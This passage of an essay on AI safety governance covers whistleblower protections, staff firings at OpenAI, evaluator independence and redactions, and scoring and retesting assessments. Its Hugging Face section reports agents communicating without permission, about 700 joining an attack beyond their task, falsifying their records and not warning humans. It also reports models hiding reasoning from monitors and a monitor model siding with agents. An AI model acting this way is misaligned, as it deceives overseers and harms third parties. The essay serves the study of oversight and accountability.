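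In January 2021, the intelligence agencies' analytic ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, reported on a similar dispute, in which analysts had complained about how the agencies handled threats to the 2020 election. He found that officials had softened or delayed some material on Russia, and that some analysts had been reluctant to put forward their work on China because they disliked the administration's policies and didn't want to help it.

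Zulauf's findings are unusually credible because they embarrassed both sides, but he didn't send them to the Senate until two months after the election. The joint assessment of the election, declassified that March, included a minority view from the national intelligence officer for cyber issues, who thought China had taken some steps to hurt Trump's chances of reelection, so readers could see the disagreement about China without relying on an ombudsman to find it.

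### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of the largest AI developers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed it anyway.

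Large developers also have to offer an anonymous channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. Heron could go on sale, and someone could misuse it, before the directors heard about the chemicals. The technician might not qualify for protection, because she may be a contractor and she knows only that a test was unsound, which doesn't show that Heron is dangerous.

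The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, protecting contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Companies have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond, and a whistleblower can go public if nobody acts in time or the danger is imminent. But the technician would still need to point to a likely breach of European law.

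US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and protect reports of security flaws or dangers to the public, even where no other law had been broken. It would also stop companies from making employees sign these rights away.

Most of these protections are designed for cases where somebody has done something wrong or dangerous. None of the three would require a company to attach a sincere technical disagreement to an assessment.

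### What the companies promise

In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. They asked for a way to raise concerns anonymously with the company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, and for freedom to speak publicly if that failed. U.S. senators wrote to OpenAI asking it to describe its policies against retaliation and to say who received reports from its whistleblowing channels.

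OpenAI has since published a policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation, and it runs an anonymous hotline. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report that the company was not following its own rules, and ruled out using non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. These promises are useful, but the channels are mainly for reporting misconduct, whereas the technician wants somebody to look at a batch of chemicals.

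Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* cites a WIRED report that at least two OpenAI employees quit because the company had become wary of publishing negative findings about AI's economic effects. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that his team was in effect becoming an advocacy arm.

### Three firings at OpenAI

The most serious test of OpenAI's promises began on October 1, 2026, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was also the technical contact for METR's separate investigation.

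OpenAI gave a general reason for the firings, writing that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It also said that the decision was not about safety concerns and that it does not fire people for raising them (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings*, 2026). The company praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

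The researchers replied in a four-page letter on October 8. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, gives the fullest account of the letter and their separate statements. They denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and denied leaking concerns to a news site about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had opened an executive's e-mail. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models open to monitoring, and the letter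 says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

They warned that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a reason to stop working with METR or to limit what outside auditors could see.

OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month, so the worst of those fears didn't come true, though critics found the assessors' access narrower than Altman had promised. The reason for the firings is harder to judge. A company that holds dangerous secrets has to enforce its rules about them, and privacy may limit what it can say about former staff. The three have an obvious interest in having their own version believed. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company can fire a troublesome employee for a real violation that it would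 have overlooked in someone else. An outsider could test this by checking whether other staff who broke the same rules kept their jobs.

In an earlier dispute, in April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, saying he had leaked information. He said the document was harmless and that he had shared it with outside researchers for feedback. He also said the company had previously warned him over a memo he sent to the board about weak security. OpenAI denied firing him over his security concerns. In both disputes, OpenAI investigated, judged and announced the result itself.

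California's law probably wouldn't settle Korbak's case, because it protects disclosures to public authorities and people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators. Whoever is right, other OpenAI employees who have read both statements still can't tell what is safe to say to METR.

### Leaving, and talking to reporters

A month before the firings, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher and gave up his shares. On September 8 he wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Two colleagues still at the company, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly said much the same.

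*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from AI staff and included some Republicans who rarely take part in these debates. But the House had only four working days left before the November election, and its leaders showed no sign of hurrying. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

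Coxon warned about the whole industry, not about a particular finding, so Anthropic had no determination to correct. His resignation may have helped prompt Altman's promise on September 12, four days after Coxon's post, to give outside evaluators employee-like access, though the companies had been under pressure since the Hugging Face break-in in July.

By November some staff were talking to reporters anonymously. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said many employees of the two companies no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Researchers reported models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.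 Several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't make it safe, and said it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Readers can't check anonymous accounts or tell whether the sources tried their companies' own channels first. Still, two dozen people probably wouldn't have taken the risk of speaking if they believed the board already knew what they knew.

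### When speaking out changed a decision

The clearest success at an AI company came from outside disclosure. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel departing employees' vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticize it. Within about a week the company dropped the threat and released most former staff from the agreements. OpenAI could easily reverse a decision about contracts, and the documents made the facts hard to dispute.

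Internal dissent succeeded in the NRC's fuel case and NASA's Starliner decision. In both, the dissenters had a technical point that others could check, and leaders could change course without giving up a policy they had already defended in public. The diplomats who wrote about Syria and the travel ban were asking leaders to give up such a policy. OpenAI's researchers also helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, apparently through ordinary meetings rather than a formal channel. The head of safety systems agreed with them, so they didn't need to get past her.

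Resignation has the weakest record, at least when the dissenter acts alone. Three American diplomats resigned over Iraq in early 2003, and the invasion went ahead. Resigning can attract attention that a memo would not, but it also removes someone who understood the problem from the institution that could fix it.

These cases make internal channels look worse than they probably are. When a quiet objection prevents a bad decision, nobody holds an inquiry, while the failures end up in official reports. Many former officials told POGO that people at a healthy agency can disagree without using the formal channel. A company therefore shouldn't treat a year without formal dissents as a good or a bad sign until it has asked its staff, anonymously, whether they would file one.

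The most useful rule for the technician is that a written objection to a draft determination goes into the assessment, and nobody can sign until someone has answered it. The company could allow five working days for the answer, and an independent director could extend that if checking the chemicals takes longer. She should be able to file an objection whether she is an employee or a contractor. If the company wants to dismiss her within two years of her objection, the same director should first review the evidence, including how the company treated other people who broke the same rule.

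The company should also write down what its staff may tell outside evaluators, and give both sides a copy. If OpenAI had such a clear list, it could show which item Korbak broke without revealing what he said.

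## Publishing the findings and checking them later

Suppose Heron's maker has answered the technician's objection and released the model. The company could truthfully announce that independent experts reviewed Heron before launch, even if all of them had thought it too dangerous to sell.

A bare statement like that gives readers no result. A summary gives them one, but its author chooses what to leave out. The public version of the American estimate on Iraq, for example, omitted many of the doubts in the original. A full report lets readers check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but they still need to know who made the final decisions about the text and whether anyone removed something important.

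### Who has the last word

In its September letter on embedded evaluators, the AI Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators keep full editorial control. A company could withhold a passage from publication only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. The forum also asks companies to encourage evaluators to report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.

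METR has sometimes accepted much less editorial independence. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell what it would have written otherwise. Evaluators have more freedom with models that anyone can download. METR lists its evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen as having "no company involvement", so no developer could edit them. However, this also meant METR had no developer to ask for training records.

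Anthropic's October terms are looser than the ones for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators will share evidence as well as conclusions. But EconoTimes reported that the company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, so a lot depends on who decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find.

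In November, OpenAI and Apollo Research agreed on more detailed terms. Apollo will publish two reports covering its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the deal.

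Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes the same finding independently. An engineer who mentions that the company skipped a test may be mistaken, so it is reasonable to want confirmation, but the rule lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm an embarrassing claim about itself. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

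OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods". In computer security, this usually means telling a company about a flaw privately and giving it time to fix it before publishing. Such a delay is sensible for a flaw in a monitoring system, but makes less sense for a finding that a model is dangerous, since customers may already be using the model.

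Critics of OpenAI's program, including those NPR quoted, have mostly complained about access. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI's power to withhold evidence is at least as serious a problem. If Apollo concluded that training had rewarded a model for deceiving its developers, OpenAI could call the training records confidential. Readers would get an alarming conclusion they couldn't check, and OpenAI could dispute it in public while holding the only proof. The ban on removing a finding because it is unfavorable helps only a little, because almost any evidence from inside OpenAI is also confidential and could be withheld for that reason.

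### What METR has disclosed about its reviews

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can handle secret material. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR could therefore see what Anthropic planned to remove from the public version, and its review discusses those redactions before assessing the report's argument. METR thought that Anthropic had mostly represented the evidence clearly, but that some parts of the report would benefit from more analysis.

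METR wrote two reviews, one of the February 11 version and one of the revised version it received on March 3. It published both, with an appendix on how they differ, and promised another if Anthropic's changes to the public version affected METR's opinion. METR (2026) did the same in May for the section of Anthropic's February risk report about AI that automates research. This is a good habit because readers can see which criticisms disappeared after a revision and ask whether Anthropic answered them or METR dropped them.

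The reviews also depend on trust. After examining an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, METR acknowledged that it had assumed Anthropic made many of its claims in good faith, and that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. So when METR agrees that a risk is very low, it means that Anthropic's account is convincing if it is honest and complete.

METR has been fairly open about redactions elsewhere too. When a reader asked about its evaluation of GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been removed: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions.

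An evaluator's statement about whether redactions affect its conclusions is more informative if the evaluator has to make one every time. An evaluator who may say only that "nothing important is missing" has to leave the statement out when something is, and few readers will notice the omission. If the contract requires either "the redactions do not affect our conclusions" or "the redactions do affect our conclusions", the company can't hide a problem by having the statement left out.

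### What a company can reasonably keep secret

Heron's maker has good reasons not to publish everything. A step-by-step account of how the model took over the simulated network would help criminals, details of its training would help rivals, and a description of a gap in the company's monitoring would help a thief. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators also need to keep some test questions secret from developers, because a test loses its value once a developer can train a model on it.

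Apollo Research has argued that an independent reviewer can examine the sensitive material and report only a conclusion, so the developer gains credibility without revealing the material. Cotra, who works at METR, thinks evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and scientists with no stake in faster development could join the debate. Readers could also tell which evaluators are competent, which they can't do from a verdict alone. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions too.

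Cotra has the better argument for most findings, because an evaluator too friendly to Heron's maker and a strict one could both write "we reviewed the evidence and consider the risk low", and outsiders couldn't tell them apart. Reporting only the conclusion suits the few findings that would themselves help someone do harm, such as which laboratory step the model explains best.

Heron's maker could meet both concerns by producing two versions of the same report. The board and any regulator with the right clearance would get the full text. The public would get a version with the redactions marked, and beside each one the evaluator would state why the text was removed and whether it makes the risk look greater or smaller. For example: "We removed two paragraphs for security reasons. They make the risk look greater than the rest of this section suggests." Such a note would inform customers without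 giving an attacker anything useful. Security redactions should also expire once the company has closed the gap in its monitoring, because it no longer needs to hide that the gap existed.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested several of these arrangements at once. The Decoder reported that after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents and open the worst to deeper investigation. METR and OpenAI reached an agreement on July 29. Platformer called OpenAI's decision to let outsiders in voluntary.

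METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains the terms of the investigation. The investigators had seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had proposed publicly and one that OpenAI added. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It told the investigators that it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to an internal system that day, and July 13 because the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. Those dates are sensible for a study of one attack, but they exclude other activity that OpenAI has disclosed. OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating without permission since May and went on compromising its own systems after July 13. The investigation also did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behavior arose in training, or whether it was part of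 a broader pattern.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six instead, over three visits between July 29 and August 16, because they kept finding that their data was incomplete.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, then some 200 more. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the break-in, so the investigators tested how much was missing. They drew 100 of the agents' messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the agent that had written each of the 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them. It then supplied about 1,200 records, some of which overlapped with the first batch, chosen with a simple search that the investigators could inspect. In a new sample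 of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to an exact action and nearly all the others to a likely author.

Any evaluator who receives a file the company selected could use the same check. Heron's evaluators could pick 20 test runs at random from the computer's log and ask to see them. If the company can produce only five, its report on the test leaves out most of what happened.

The investigation still had important limits. The investigators could not question the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. They could request data from OpenAI but not search its systems themselves. Some agents had falsified small parts of their own records. Most of the records were extremely long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it accounted for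 the other 5% of the agents. They found that it often sided with the agent whose record it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Outside investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were in contact with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. The investigators searched all the records for agents that tried to warn a human. At most six briefly considered it, and none did. These findings don't depend on OpenAI's account, which the investigators hadn't seen before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the outside work informed its analysis.

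OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report included more than 100 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked them as paraphrases. A statement on the first page says that the text notes any other removal important to the conclusions. One note marks the removal of some context about how the main model was trained and used, which is a trade secret but also bears on why the model behaved as it did.

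In an unusually frank footnote, METR says it knew that a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected its choices while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. METR stands by its substantive claims, but the footnote describes a mild form of what intelligence officers sometimes do when they shade their reports to superiors, though in METR's case to protect future investigations rather than anybody's career.

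In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) calls OpenAI's sharing of the records an excellent precedent. He was the investigator from Redwood, so he is hardly neutral, but few companies have given outsiders this much material about their own failure. Some readers objected that no other industry would call a report independent if the company could redact it and decline to invite the investigators back. American air-crash investigators also depend on help from the manufacturer's engineers, but the manufacturer can't edit their report. Both views are reasonable. The investigation is good evidence about what happened in that week of July, but it doesn't cover the weeks that OpenAI left out.

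### Scoring ten probabilities

A company can publish an honest report and still be wrong, so somebody should compare its judgments with what happens next. If the assessors stated probabilities, the Brier score makes this easy. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between each stated probability, written as a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

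An assessor gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 30% chance but writes 10% to please her boss. Her expected score is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25. If she writes 30%, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, which is better because lower scores are better.

Heron's maker could score two sets of numbers, the ones its assessors first wrote down and the ones it published. Here are ten invented statements about what would happen in the six months after release:

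| Statement | Assessors | Published | Happened? | Assessors' squared error | Published squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders get around Heron's safeguards | 90% | 70% | Yes | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Heron takes over the unguarded network in a repeat test | 80% | 60% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Better tools add 10 points to its capture-the-flag score | 70% | 50% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Heron takes over a guarded network | 70% | 50% | No | 0.49 | 0.25 |
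| A security firm links Heron to a break-in | 60% | 40% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Heron finds a serious new software flaw unaided | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Further training doubles its biology score | 30% | 10% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| A user extracts forbidden laboratory instructions | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Someone steals the model | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A rival finds a dangerous skill the assessors missed | 10% | 10% | No | 0.01 | 0.01 |
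| **Average** | **48%** | **33%** | **5 of 10** | **0.150** | **0.199** |

The assessors' forecasts were more accurate than those in the published report. They expected about five of these events and five happened, while the published numbers implied only about three. This suggests that somebody changed the numbers between the first draft and the final one, which made Heron look safer than it was.

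But ten statements are too few to prove it. If the published numbers had been right and the events were independent, five or more of the events would still have happened about 18% of the time. With 50 statements and the same pattern, that chance would fall below 1%, so a company needs to track the results across several models and years. Someone with no stake in the result should rule on whether each event happened, because Mandel and Barnes found that this is sometimes unclear.

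The Brier score is also nearly useless for judging forecasts of rare disasters. In a year without a catastrophe, a company that put the risk at 1% and another that put it at 0.01% would get almost the same score. Assessors can instead score the smaller claims that the estimate depends on, such as whether novices using Heron can finish a practice task.

### Repeating tests and watching the released model

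Another team should also repeat some of the tests run by Heron's evaluators, as engineers did with a random fifth of the pollution readings in Gujarat. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The tests to repeat should be drawn by lottery, because if the company chooses, it will probably repeat the tests with alarming results and leave the reassuring ones alone.

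The second team needs to make enough attempts to distinguish a real difference from chance. Heron's first evaluators took over the simulated network in three attempts out of ten. If the second team succeeds in seven out of ten, the gap could still be chance, because two equally good teams, each with a true success rate of 50%, would differ by at least that much about one time in nine. If the results are 15 out of 50 and 35 out of 50, chance is no longer a believable explanation, and the two teams should compare their tools and prompts.

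Repeating an evaluation also requires the same model, so the company should keep a locked copy of every version it has assessed, along with the tools and settings used in the tests. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons for shutting away the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but nobody can test an explanation of that model's behavior until OpenAI lets someone use it again under tight controls.

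Some tests should be repeated even if nobody doubts the first result, because circumstances change. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing again when a model gets new tools or a significant update, and when research elsewhere gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. A finding in April that Heron can't beat a guarded network may be out of date by August if someone has published better software for running Heron.

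The company can learn the most from what customers and criminals do with Heron. If an attacker uses it to take over a guarded network, the company should go back to the assessment and find out which step failed. The evaluators may have put too little effort into elicitation, the company may have changed the model after the tests, or someone may have softened the finding. The dated drafts and the test plan should show which of these happened.

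Six months with no reported harm is much weaker evidence. If investigators link only one break-in in ten to the model that helped with it, there is about a 73% chance (0.9³) that three break-ins using Heron would all go unlinked. And if the company restricted Heron because of a "reached" finding, the lack of harm may only mean that the restrictions worked. Executives who want looser rules will be tempted to cite the lack of harm as proof that the assessors exaggerated.

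Checks that begin at release also miss models that no one releases, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated at regular intervals instead of at each launch. Heron's maker could schedule its own reviews the same way. Every six months, people who didn't sign the original determinations would recheck all the models in use, inside the company as well as outside, and publish a correction for each finding that turned out to be wrong.
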